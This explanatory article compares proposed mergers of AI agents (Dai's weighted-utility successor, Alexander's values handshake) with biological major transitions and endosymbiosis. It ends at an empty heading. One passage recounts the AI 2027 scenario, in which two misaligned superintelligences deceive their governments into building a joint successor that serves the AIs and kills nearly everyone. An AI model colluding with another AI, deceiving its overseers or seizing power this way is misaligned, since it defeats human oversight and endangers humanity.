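# Major evolutionary transitions and political unions as analogies for merging AI agents

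## What does it mean for AI agents to merge, and what is it compared with?

A union is any lasting arrangement in which formerly independent parties act as one, in some matters or in all. For example, animal cells descend from cells that lived on their own, England and Scotland shared a crown for a century before they shared a parliament, and companies often buy one another. Since at least 2008, some writers on artificial intelligence have expected advanced AI agents, meaning programs that pursue goals by choosing their own actions, to form unions too. Two agents with different goals could trade, fight or merge. In a merger, one new agent would replace them both, take over their resources and pursue a combination of their goals that they had agreed on beforehand.

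The merger these writers have in mind is a deal between parties that could refuse it, which is why it is compared with mergers of kingdoms and companies. It has nothing to do with the engineering practice of averaging the internal parameters of two neural networks, where nobody bargains and neither network has anything to hand over.

### Utility functions and the weighted average

The proposal uses utility functions, a concept from economics. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability. Suppose an agent values no paperclips at 0, one ton at 1 and two tons at 1.5. Offered one ton for certain or a coin toss between two tons and nothing, it takes the certain ton, because 1 is more than 0.75. The scale of the numbers is arbitrary, so multiplying them all by ten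 doesn't change the agent's choices, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature.

We don't yet know whether present AI systems fit this description. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues use utility functions to study how coherent AI systems' preferences are, but they start by granting that it is unclear whether current AIs have meaningful values. Writers on mergers mostly assume that AI agents have utility functions and ask what would follow.

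Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, described a way for AIs to merge in *trade or merge?*, a July 2008 message to the SL4 mailing list. Two AIs that want to cooperate build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI needs to check only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed function. Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge in this way into a "singleton", a single agent with no rivals left.

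He also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. Such minds could all adopt the same combined utility function while remaining separate, provided that someone, such as a third party they all trust, enforces and verifies the change. This route may stop short of a singleton, because once only two groups remain, there is no third party left.

Why a weighted average, and not some other formula? The usual justification is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Assume that the merged agent is itself an expected-utility maximiser, and that it never goes against a preference that all the original parties share. Then its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs. For two parties A and B:

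U = w<sub>A</sub>U<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>U<sub>B</sub>

The weights w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub> set how much each party's goals count. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) has a section on two agents that build a third, whose bargaining could consist of choosing these two numbers. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which weights to choose, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the theorem's use as a guide to designing AI systems that serve many people at once. It argues that other ways of combining preferences may often work better in practice, even if one accepts the weighted sum as the ideal.

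### The values handshake

Ten years after Dai, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed basing the weights on each side's chance of winning a war. His essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) appeared on April Fools' Day and ends with a half-serious proof of God's existence, but its bargaining argument does not depend on the theology. In the essay's example, humans build an AI whose goal is to convert the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is thumbtacks, and the two AIs expand until they meet.

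A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI could fight, but Alexander lists several drawbacks. Either might lose everything. Both would have to put resources into weapons that they would rather use for paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might end up weak enough for a third party to defeat, and a desperate loser might destroy what they were fighting over out of spite. Two superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) might also both be able to predict who would win, which would make fighting pointless. They could instead make what Alexander called a values handshake, in which both rewrite themselves as an agreed successor. If they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, the successor would want paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

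Alexander saw two advantages in the handshake over an ordinary peace treaty, which could give each AI half the universe. Some resources may suit paperclips better and others thumbtacks, and a single owner with both aims can put each resource to its best use without trading. The merged AI would also face outside threats as one party.

He allowed that the weights might not match the agents' strength. A strong agent might give a weak one more weight than the weak one's odds of victory warrant, because it would want the same treatment in the possible world where it was the weak one. That argument relies on a good deal of contested decision theory, while weighting by the odds of victory requires only that both sides know the odds and want to avoid the losses of war.

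### A worked example

Suppose agent A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war against agent B, and both know it. There are three possible outcomes: all resources go to A's goal, all go to B's, or each goes to whichever goal it suits better. Each agent scores the outcomes from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), and the merged agent weights A's score by 0.6 and B's by 0.4.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to the merged agent |
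|---|---|---|---|
| All to A's goal | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| All to B's goal | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Compromise | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |
| War, before its costs | 6 | 4 | not on offer |

The merged agent picks the compromise because its weighted score, 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6, is higher than the 6 and 4 of the other two options. War is a gamble between the first two rows. A has a 60% chance of getting ten points and B has a 40% chance, so A expects 6 and B expects 4 before any losses from fighting. If each loses one point in the fighting, they expect 5 and 3. The compromise gives A 8 and B 7, so both have reason to sign.

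The merged agent still chooses the compromise with any weight for A between about 0.27 and 0.78, but its choice is sensitive to the scales the parties use. If B multiplies all its numbers by ten, which doesn't change its own preferences, and keeps its weight of 0.4, the three totals become 6, 40 and 32.8, and the merged agent gives everything to B. The parties therefore have to agree on a common scale before a weight means anything. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues against starting with weights and favours bargaining solutions, which are rules that pick an efficient outcome directly and derive the weights from it.

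### Mergers that one side would refuse

Alexander's rule fails if A's chance of victory rises to 0.9. The merged agent then scores A's favourite outcome at 9 and the compromise at 7.9, so it chooses A's favourite and B gets nothing. War would have given B an expected value of 1, before subtracting B's losses from the fighting. Unless those losses would exceed 1, B does better to refuse the merger and risk war.

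Within two months of his first message, Dai (2008) described a problem with merging in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. He imagined one AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise, and another with the same utility function for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they ruin each other in a war or take half the universe each. A successor that maximises the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal has the better chance, even if the difference is tiny. The AI whose goal has the slightly worse chance can foresee this, so it refuses to merge.

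A merged successor that gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks a weight of 0.4 will not necessarily make both. If a ton of steel yields equal numbers of each, and each original AI values the billionth item as much as the first, the successor will make only paperclips. It will make a mix if some materials are better suited to thumbtacks, or if each additional item is worth less than the last.

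A coin toss solves most of this problem. The paperclip and staple AIs can toss a coin they both trust and then build a successor devoted to the winner's goal, so each has an even chance. In the numerical example with odds of 0.9, a fair toss between A's favourite outcome and the compromise gives A an expected 9 and B an expected 3.5. War would give them 9 and 1, minus the losses from fighting. But the AIs have to toss the coin before they build the successor. An expected-utility maximiser never values a gamble above its best prize, so the successor would have no reason of its own to toss the coin. Dai concluded that standard decision theory suits individuals, and that AIs which represent groups may need a wider notion of rationality. He later turned to cooperative game theory, which studies agreements that the parties can enforce, because its solutions have to give each AI enough reason to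 merge.

Differences of belief can also make AIs prefer to stay separate, as in Dai's second example. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they believe in different combinations. If they stay separate, each expects 2.7 units from its attempt, which is more than the dollar is worth to it, so it goes ahead. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each combination a probability of 45% and expects only 1.35 units from an attempt, so it leaves the safe shut.

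*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) works out what a merged agent should do when its makers disagree about the facts. Maximizing a sum of the makers' utilities with fixed weights is then no longer Pareto optimal in general, which means that some other policy would be better for one maker, by that maker's own beliefs, and worse for none. An efficient policy instead shifts weight toward the makers whose beliefs better predict the agent's observations, as if the makers had placed bets with each other. Each maker accepts these terms because it expects to win. As observations come in, however, the agent may give less and less weight to the goals of a maker whose beliefs are wrong.

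Despite these problems, the weighted average does what Dai and Alexander wanted when the parties share beliefs, know the odds and have a good compromise available. In other cases they need a lottery or shifting weights, which makes the merged agent more complicated than an average of two numbers.

### Companies, marriages and older unions

Dai compared merging AIs with companies from the start. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge, and he thought AIs would face the same choice, but that merging would be easier for them relative to trading. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has made the same comparison because a company comes close to having an explicit goal, shareholder value, which makes it easy to combine with another. He added royal marriages, such as the one that led to the unification of Spain, because a whole country's interests are hard to write down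 and its royal family's are much simpler. *Servant of Many Masters* covers both human and artificial cases with one model, in which the makers may be individuals, companies or states, and the agent they obtain may be a robot or a corporation.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote, models a merger on a treaty between states. An American and a Chinese superintelligence, each with goals its makers never intended, persuade their governments to end an arms race by replacing both systems with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. The governments believe it will serve both nations, but it serves the two AIs and eventually kills nearly everyone. A merger can thus suit both parties and still be a disaster for people outside it. According to an appendix, nobody could build such a successor today, but the task is expected to become easy once people know how to make a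 superintelligence follow a specification.

The older unions fall into four kinds. In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced independently become able to reproduce only as parts of a larger individual. Mitochondria, which supply most animal and plant cells with energy, descend from bacteria that went through such a transition. In a personal union, two or more states share a monarch but keep separate laws and institutions, as England and Scotland did from 1603 to 1707. A federation, such as Switzerland or the United States, is a state in which central and regional governments each hold powers that the other cannot remove alone. A firm brings assets and people's work under one management instead of leaving separate owners and workers to deal with each other by contract.

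Biological and political unions form in different ways, so comparing them with mergers of AI agents requires questions that make sense for all three. Four are enough: what the parties gain by acting as one, what aligns their interests once they have joined, what stops them from leaving, and what happens to a part that defects, meaning that it benefits itself at the expense of the union.

When two AI agents merge as Dai described, they avoid losses from conflict and haggling and make better use of their joint resources. Their interests need no further aligning, because the merged agent has only one utility function. Neither can leave, because each has handed over everything it owned, and no separate part remains that could defect. Older biological and political unions seldom dissolve their members so completely. A cell in an animal's body can still start dividing independently of the rest,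 and a province usually keeps officials who could govern it alone.

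## When does a group of organisms become a single organism?

Biologists treat an animal's many cells as one organism, but not a flock of geese, although geese also cooperate. In their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that life became more complex through a small number of major transitions. Genes formed genomes, simple cells formed the more complex cells of plants and animals, some of those cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. Biologists have since tried to explain why a few groups became organisms while most did not.

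### Two conditions

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a group to become a single organism. Its members must depend on each other, so that they can no longer reproduce outside the group. Conflict within the group must also be negligible, so that biologists can treat the group as one individual that natural selection shapes to maximize its reproductive success. Many cooperative groups meet only one of these conditions, or neither.

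| Group | Mutual dependence? | Negligible conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal or plant | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bee colony | Yes | No |
| Social aphid colony | No | Yes |
| *Dictyostelium* slime mould | No | No |
| Human society | No | No |

*Dictyostelium* slime moulds can live as single cells for many generations. When they starve, the cells gather into a fruiting body, in which some form a stalk and die while others become spores and disperse. The cells can reproduce without the group, and selection can favour cheats, which benefit from the group without contributing their share.

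Some aphid colonies have soldiers that defend the rest. Aphids can reproduce asexually, so colony members may be clones with little to compete over, but the breeders could still reproduce without the soldiers. In *Melipona* bees, by contrast, queens and workers need each other, but 5–14% of individuals compete to become queens, which wastes labour because a colony needs far fewer.

According to *Human societal development*, some scientists have suggested since the mid-1990s that human society is turning into a new level of organisation above the individual person. This does not contradict the table, because a society could be moving in that direction without having met either condition yet.

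A colony may also act as one organism in some matters and not in others. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, queens and workers cooperate fully when they forage or remove waste, but conflict over how much to invest in males and females. *Contextual organismality* therefore focuses less on whether to call a group an organism than on the ecological processes that strengthen or dissolve its unity.

### From cooperation to dependence

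West and colleagues divide a transition into two steps. In the first, individuals form a cooperative group. The group has to offer some advantage, such as protection from predators, and the benefits have to go to the cooperators or their relatives. Otherwise cheats would outcompete the cooperators. In the second step, the group becomes an individual as its members specialise, coordinate and lose the ability to reproduce alone.

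Specialisation helps when doubling the effort spent on a task more than doubles the result. Suppose a cell that spends half its effort on swimming achieves only a quarter of what it would with full effort, and the same is true of reproduction. Two cells that each divide their effort evenly would together achieve half of what one cell could achieve at each task with full effort. If one cell only swims and the other only reproduces, they achieve twice as much of both. Cells specialise this way in some colonies of volvocine green algae, where small cells beat their tails to keep the colony afloat and large cells reproduce.

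Among members of one species, specialisation should evolve only after groups have formed, so the advantages of having different cell types may not explain why cells first stayed together. But partners from different species may already be good at different things when they meet.

Coordination also requires signals that members can trust. Signals stay reliable if nobody can fake them, if faking them would harm the faker more than it helps, or if sender and receiver have a common interest. In experiments with bacteria, selection favoured chemical signalling among close relatives and disfavoured it among distant ones, which supports the role of common interest.

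Specialists can eventually lose the ability to do anything else. In the higher termites, queens can no longer rear their own young and workers can no longer reproduce. West and colleagues note that few researchers have studied why such abilities disappear, so this last stage of the process is the least understood.

### Hamilton's rule

A cell that only swims leaves no offspring, so it isn't obvious how natural selection could favour it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard answer in 1964. A gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread because the relatives may carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

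rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and r is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that they share a copy of a gene through common descent. Relatedness is 1 for clones, 0.5 for parent and child or for full siblings, and 0.25 for half-siblings. If an animal gives up two offspring so that its full sister can have five more, then rB is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than 2, so selection favours helping. If the sister would have only three more, rB is 1.5 and selection opposes helping.

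Many insect colonies began with daughters that stayed to help their mother. Such a daughter's alternatives are to raise b extra siblings or c offspring of her own, and selection favours staying if

r<sub>sib</sub> × b > r<sub>off</sub> × c

where r<sub>sib</sub> is her relatedness to the siblings and r<sub>off</sub> her relatedness to her own offspring. Suppose she could raise three siblings or two offspring. If her mother has only ever had one mate, the siblings are full siblings, and staying gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 against 2 × 0.5 = 1. If every sibling has a different father, staying gives only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so she does better to leave.

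With half-siblings, then, she leaves even though the family would produce more young if she stayed. This happens whenever she could raise between one and two half-siblings for each offspring she gives up. It never happens with full siblings, because the choice that yields more young is also better for her genes. The same holds for clones, where both relatedness values are 1.

West and colleagues conclude that a large benefit from cooperation cannot make up for low relatedness in a major transition. Under Hamilton's rule, half-siblings would cooperate if helping were productive enough, but their interests would still conflict, and a major transition requires such conflict to be negligible.

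### Relatives and strangers

*Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions* (Queller, 2000) distinguishes fraternal transitions, which join relatives, from egalitarian ones, which join unrelated partners. Bodies and insect colonies came from fraternal transitions, while the complex cell came from an egalitarian one, in which the bacterial ancestors of mitochondria joined with another cell.

In a fraternal transition, most members can stop reproducing. A muscle cell doesn't produce offspring, but eggs or sperm carry copies of its genes to the next generation. Unrelated partners don't carry copies of each other's genes, so both have to keep reproducing. Their interests can still align if they can only reproduce together. For example, a bacterium that spreads only from a host to the host's offspring leaves more descendants when the host has more offspring.

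Relatedness matters even here, because a host may carry several strains of the bacterium. A strain can gain at the others' expense by taking more from the host, whereas clones gain nothing by competing with each other. West and colleagues acknowledge that biologists lack a formal theory of how conflict between species disappears. Biologists also have much better evidence about fraternal transitions, because these have happened more often and usually more recently.

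### Staying together or gathering

Multicellular groups form in two ways. In clonal group formation, daughter cells stay attached after the parent cell divides. In aggregation, separate cells gather, as in slime moulds. Multicellular groups have evolved independently at least 25 times according to Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) in *Multicellularity in animals*, and more than 50 times according to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*. Most of these groups are simple, and their cells can still survive and reproduce alone.

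Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, tested whether the way a group forms affects what it becomes. They compared 168 species, of which 149 form groups clonally and 19 by aggregation. They counted a species as obligately multicellular if it can complete its life cycle only as a multicellular organism. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had become obligately multicellular, but none of the five aggregating lineages had. An aggregating species would meet the definition if its cells always had to gather to complete the life cycle.

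Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups contained about 100 times as many cells on average, but sizes varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant.

Five aggregating lineages are a small sample, and Fisher and colleagues inferred relatedness from how groups form instead of measuring it. Cells that gather can still be very closely related, with relatedness as high as 0.98. However, an earlier experiment supports relatedness as a cause and not just a correlate. When researchers kept *Dictyostelium discoideum* at low relatedness, it lost the ability to form its cooperative fruiting bodies.

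Habitat may explain why some lineages formed groups clonally, with cells staying together after dividing, while in others separate cells gathered. Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020) examined 14 origins of multicellularity in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*. All eight lineages that originated in water formed groups clonally, compared with two of the six that originated on land. One possible reason is that currents disperse cells that separate, while cells on land can crawl back together. Six of the aquatic lineages became obligately multicellular, but only one of the land lineages did.

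Water and clonality occur together so often that their effects are hard to tell apart. Fungi, the only land lineage that became obligately multicellular, count as clonal, which favours clonality as the explanation. But some biologists doubt that fungi fit either category, because fungal threads can contain many nuclei without forming groups of separate cells. Clonality alone is also not enough, since three of the 12 clonal lineages in the 2013 comparison never became obligately multicellular.

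Insects show a similar pattern. According to West and colleagues, obligate eusociality, in which colonies cannot do without their non-breeding workers, arose only where offspring stayed to help their parents and the parents were either asexual or monogamous for life. In some species queens now mate with several males, but this evolved after eusociality did.

### The dispute over policing

Close relatedness removes the reason for conflict. A group can also suppress conflict, as honeybees do, by ensuring that cheating brings no benefit. A worker honeybee can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers destroy these eggs. This policing works so well that selection favours workers that don't try to reproduce.

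Policing depends on relatedness. If a queen mates once, her workers are related by 0.375 to each other's sons and by only 0.25 to their brothers, the queen's sons, so they gain nothing genetically by replacing nephews with brothers. Honeybee queens, however, mate with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker is related by only 0.125 to a half-sister's son, and she does better genetically by destroying his egg and raising a brother.

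West and colleagues argue that policing played a minor role in fraternal transitions. Bodies began as groups of clones and obligately eusocial colonies began as monogamous families, so there was little competition to suppress. Complete suppression is also hard to evolve, because the gains from more policing often level off before cheating stops. They make an exception for bees, ants and wasps, in which policing may have been needed to finish a transition that monogamy had started.

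*Collective action in the fraternal transitions* gives coercion a larger role. In a very large colony or body, many members do the same job, so one more worker may add almost nothing. The benefit in Hamilton's rule is then tiny, which makes it hard to explain why that worker would give up reproducing. Coercion may explain it, because a worker that can't reproduce successfully gives up little by helping.

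Jacobus Boomsma, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, takes the opposite view. In *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, Boomsma and Gawne (2018) argue that no major transition needed a reduction in conflict to get started. In their view, colonies needed strictly monogamous parents, just as complex bodies needed to start from a single cell. Neither condition was sufficient, but each made the group's members as closely related as possible from the outset.

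Boomsma developed the argument in a 2022 book, *Domains and Major Transitions of Social Evolution*. In his account, transitions start only in closed groups, which admit no new genes after two founders commit to each other for life. Helpers are then as closely related to their siblings as to any offspring they might have, so there is no conflict to resolve. If, for many generations, helping stays even slightly more productive than breeding, helpers evolve into a permanent caste that can no longer mate. Policing evolves later and only refines an organism that already exists.

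In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) agrees that multicellularity began without conflict, because the first small groups of cells were clones. But he argues that this was possible only because, in earlier transitions, cells had evolved ways to control genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome and to limit conflict between the nucleus and organelles such as mitochondria.

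Bourke disagrees with Boomsma about insect colonies because a family is not a clone, even when the parents are monogamous. A daughter of monogamous parents is equally related to her siblings and her own offspring, so her decision to stay and help creates no conflict. But two other decisions also matter, and those can create conflict.

One such conflict is over whether a larva grows into a worker or a queen. A colony does best with a certain ratio of workers to queens, so if one larva becomes a worker, a sister can become a queen in her place. The larva is related by 0.5 to her own offspring but only by 0.25 to her sister's (0.375 in ants, bees and wasps), so she does better as a queen. Bourke concedes that this conflict may often have had no effect, because the adults could control how larvae developed.

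The remaining decision is whether a worker keeps the ability to mate and replace the queen. A worker that replaced the queen would have offspring instead of siblings, and its relatedness to either is 0.5. But the queen would have grandchildren instead of offspring, and the other workers would have nieces and nephews instead of siblings, so both would lose. In a small early colony, where the queen might soon die and a worker had few rivals, selection could have favoured workers that kept this ability. In a clone, all these relatedness values are 1, so this conflict does not arise.

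A worker can replace the queen in this way only if she can mate with an outsider, which Boomsma's closed groups would prevent. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the ancestors of today's colonies were closed. Evolutionary family trees give some support to Boomsma's prediction that today's colonies did not descend from open societies. But Bourke notes that bumblebee workers still have sperm-storage organs and that workers lack ovaries in only a few kinds of ant. This suggests that workers lost their reproductive abilities gradually, and that closure could be a result of the transition instead of a precondition for it.

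Bourke also argues that a transition can create new conflicts. Larger bodies required more cell divisions, which led to more mutations and a greater risk of cancer. In insect colonies, workers and queens conflict over who produces the males, and workers sometimes kill their queen. Boomsma holds that conflicts in a closed group affect how it divides resources, such as between sons and daughters, but not how it acquires them. Bourke replies that they can affect both, since every larva that becomes a surplus queen leaves one fewer worker to gather resources. He adds that lineages destroyed by internal conflict are no longer here to study, so the survivors may make the past look more harmonious than it was.

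The biologists Boomsma and Bourke both accept that colonies with permanent castes began in monogamous families, and neither describes a case in which policing turned a group of poorly related individuals into an organism. But Boomsma thinks the transition is complete once workers can no longer become anything else, while Bourke thinks it continues until the group is as unified as it will ever be. The naked mole-rat, for example, is a burrowing rodent whose breeders and workers cannot produce young without each other. Its colonies fail Boomsma's test because they are open to outside mates and have no permanent worker caste, but Bourke considers them almost as unified as an organism.

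## How did free-living bacteria become parts of other cells?

Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae, descend from free-living bacteria, as mitochondria do. In each case, a bacterium started living inside a larger cell, an arrangement biologists call endosymbiosis, and its descendants became organelles, or working parts of that cell.

The partners were unequal as well as unrelated, because one lived inside the other and came to depend on it for almost everything. Both mergers happened more than a billion years ago. Biologists reconstruct them from the genes of living species, younger partnerships and, recently, experiments.

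### From bacterium to organelle

In the usual account, a cell takes in a bacterium, perhaps as food, and doesn't digest it. The two then exchange metabolites, the small molecules that cells use as nutrients and building blocks. The bacterium might supply sugar it makes using sunlight and receive nitrogen compounds in return. Its descendants later begin to divide in step with the host, so each daughter cell inherits some of them and the partners' interests align.

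Copies of the bacterium's genes also end up in the host's nucleus, which holds most of the cell's DNA. The host makes proteins from these copies and sends the proteins into the bacterium. The bacterium then no longer needs its own versions of the genes, and mutations eventually destroy them.

Getting the proteins back in is a major obstacle. As Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, bacteria have machinery for moving proteins outwards, but it can't simply run in reverse. Mitochondria and chloroplasts evolved new machinery to import them. Most of the proteins they import carry a tag at one end, the transit peptide. Receptors on the organelle's surface bind to the tag, and channels then let the protein through the membranes. Most biologists use protein import to distinguish an organelle from a resident bacterium.

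### Where the genes went

Human mitochondria still have genes for 13 proteins. *Mitochondrial Proteomes in Neural Cells* puts these at about 1% of all mitochondrial proteins and cites an inventory of 1,136. The bacterium *Mesorhizobium loti*, a living relative of the mitochondrion's ancestor, has genes for more than 6,700 proteins, according to *A Census of Nuclear Cyanobacterial Recruits in the Plant Kingdom*. Some of the missing genes moved to the nucleus. Some had no use inside a host and disappeared, and host genes took over the work of others.

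Chloroplasts have lost genes too. Those of land plants have about 90 protein-coding genes, whereas cyanobacteria, the group their ancestor belonged to, have 3,000–7,500, as *Understanding protein import in diverse non-green plastids* reports. Many of the lost genes are now in the nucleus. In *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that geneticists often study, about 18% of nuclear genes, or roughly 4,500, come from cyanobacteria, according to a 2002 estimate that Zhong, Kuijl-van den Berg and Chung (2026) cite in *Plastid genes in motion*. Some of the proteins these genes encode now work outside the chloroplast.

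Chloroplast DNA still moves to the nucleus, and Huang, Ayliffe and Timmis measured how often in *Direct measurement of the transfer rate of chloroplast DNA into the nucleus* (2003). They gave tobacco chloroplasts a gene that works only in the nucleus, where it makes the plant resistant to the antibiotic kanamycin. They fertilised ordinary plants with pollen from the modified ones. Tobacco seedlings normally inherit chloroplasts only from the mother plant, so a resistant seedling must have received the gene through the nuclear DNA in the pollen. Of about 250,000 seedlings, 16 were resistant, according to the news report *Chloroplast transfer* (2003), so the gene had moved in about one of every 16,000 pollen grains.

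This rate measures how often DNA moves, whether or not the genes it carries still work. Huang and colleagues had built their gene to work in the nucleus. An ordinary chloroplast gene that lands there usually stays inactive because it lacks the DNA sequences that would switch it on. Even if it were switched on, its protein couldn't enter the chloroplast without a tag.

Zhong and colleagues describe how the DNA gets to the nucleus. Heat can burst chloroplasts and release their DNA. Chloroplasts also break down as pollen matures, which may be why transfer is so common in pollen. Most of the DNA that reaches the nucleus never becomes part of a chromosome, because it can join only where a chromosome has broken. In a 2025 experiment, transfer was markedly more common in tobacco plants with a defect in either of two systems for repairing such breaks. Repair therefore limits the flow of genes, although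 it may not have evolved for that purpose.

### Why transfer runs mostly one way

A cell usually contains many mitochondria or chloroplasts and can survive if one bursts, but it can't survive losing its only nucleus. Organelle DNA therefore has more chances to reach the nucleus than nuclear DNA has to reach the organelles. Pieces of nuclear DNA turn up in plant mitochondria, but they rarely work as genes there.

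A gene may also last longer in the nucleus. Organelle genomes mostly reproduce asexually, so harmful mutations tend to build up in them, a process called Muller's ratchet. Photosynthesis and respiration also produce free radicals, which damage nearby DNA. This explanation works better for animals than for plants, because genes in plant organelles mutate more slowly than those in the nucleus.

The process would favour the nucleus even if mutation rates were the same in both places. Suppose a gene has working copies in the nucleus and the organelle. If a mutation destroys the nuclear copy, the organelle copy keeps the cell alive, and another copy may reach the nucleus later. If a mutation destroys the organelle copy throughout a lineage, its cells depend on the nuclear copy from then on, because genes have no regular route back to the organelle. After enough transfers, the gene is likely to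 end up only in the nucleus.

The chloroplast gene *RPS16* is in an intermediate state in the plant *Arabidopsis*. A nuclear gene has taken over its work of helping to build the machinery for making proteins. Zhong and colleagues report that a 2025 experiment found the chloroplast version to be a pseudogene, a remnant that no longer functions. The plant still copies it into RNA, the first step in making a protein.

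Each such loss is harmless to the bacterium at the time, because the host already supplies the protein. But together the losses remove its outside option, meaning what it would get by leaving. According to Sørensen and colleagues, a bacterium that receives only metabolites from its host should in theory be able to live elsewhere if something else provided them, but one that depends on proteins from the host's genes can't, however good its surroundings.

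### Why some genes stay behind

If transfer is so hard to reverse, why do organelles have any genes left? *A Census of Nuclear Cyanobacterial Recruits in the Plant Kingdom* describes one model in which transfer stops only when all the coding DNA has moved. Some mitochondria have lost their whole genome, but most have kept a few genes for over a billion years. Different lineages have often kept the same ones, which suggests that something keeps these genes in place.

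One explanation for why mitochondria and chloroplasts kept some of their genes is that some proteins are hard to import. Most of the proteins that mitochondria still make sit inside membranes and repel water. If the cell made them outside the mitochondrion, they might clump together or end up in the wrong membrane. But chloroplasts have also kept the gene for the larger part of Rubisco, a water-soluble enzyme that captures carbon dioxide.

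The biochemist John F. Allen proposed instead that organelles keep the genes whose activity they need to control locally. Respiration and photosynthesis pass electrons along a chain of proteins, and a fault in the chain can produce harmful molecules. A cell may contain hundreds of mitochondria, and only some of them may need more of a certain protein. A mitochondrion with its own gene for the protein can make more when it needs to, whereas the nucleus would send the protein to all of them.

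These explanations are hard to test against each other because many of the proteins that repel water are also at the centre of the electron chain. The mitochondria without genomes fit both explanations. They belong mostly to organisms that live without oxygen and have lost the chain, so they need neither the proteins nor local control over them.

Differences in the genetic code may also have helped to stop genes from moving to the nucleus in animals. One three-letter sequence that means "stop" in the nucleus stands for an amino acid in animal mitochondria, so a gene that moved would produce a protein that ends too early. But plant mitochondria use the standard code and have also kept some genes.

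### Younger organelles

Some more recent partnerships show that a bacterium can become an organelle even if few or none of its genes move to the nucleus. One is in *Paulinella*, a group of amoebae whose photosynthetic organelles evolved from a different cyanobacterium than plant chloroplasts did. Another is in the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, which contains a bacterium that turns nitrogen gas into compounds the alga can use. *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (Coale, Loconte and colleagues, 2024) reclassified this bacterium as an organelle, the "nitroplast". It divides in coordination with its host and imports proteins that the host makes. The host makes about half of the proteins the nitroplast needs, according to the Advanced Light Source, the California X-ray facility where the researchers imaged the cells.

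Sørensen and colleagues compare these two cases with less integrated ones:

| Host and resident | Age (million years) | Resident's genome (million DNA letters) | Host proteins found in or around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paulinella* and its photosynthetic organelle | 90–140 | about 1 | hundreds |
| *Braarudosphaera* and its nitroplast | about 91 | about 1.4 | more than 350 |
| *Angomonas*, a single-celled gut dweller of insects, and its bacterium | 40–120 | 0.8 | 7 |
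| *Epithemia*, an alga, and its nitrogen-fixing bacterium | 12–35 | 2.5–3.0 | 6 |
| Pea aphid and *Buchnera* | over 100 | 0.64 | 1 |

Age and a small genome don't seem to be enough to turn a bacterium into an organelle that depends on imported proteins. *Buchnera*, which makes amino acids missing from the aphid's diet of plant sap, is about as old as the nitroplast and has less than half as much DNA. But *Buchnera* and the aphid, which each do some of the steps in making the amino acids, seem to exchange mainly metabolites rather than proteins. The survey of proteins in aphids could have missed some imports, however, because it detected only 1,940 of about 34,600 predicted proteins. West and colleagues still count the aphid and *Buchnera* as a completed major transition, because each needs the other and there seems to be little conflict between them.

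Gene transfer played only a small part in these mergers. *Paulinella* has about 60 nuclear genes from its organelle's ancestor and about 170 from other bacteria, but most of the proteins it sends to the organelle come from its own older genes. Researchers have found no genes from the nitroplast's ancestor in its host's nucleus, and no working *Buchnera* genes in the aphid's nucleus.

Sørensen and colleagues therefore suggest that protein import can come first. In their account, the host first sends in a few proteins that influence the bacterium's behaviour. One of the host's proteins then happens to do the same job as a bacterial one, and the bacterium's gene for that job decays. If a general import tag evolves, hundreds of other proteins can follow. The bacterium loses its independence this way too, even if none of its genes survive in the nucleus.

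In *Living together*, Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek (2026) count the nitroplast as the fourth independent case in which a bacterium gave a complex cell a new function in this way, after mitochondria, chloroplasts and the *Paulinella* organelle. These cases have led to very different numbers of species. The cell that first acquired chloroplasts has an estimated 450,000–500,000 descendant species today, while biologists know of only a few species of photosynthetic *Paulinella*.

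### Bacteria implanted in a fungus

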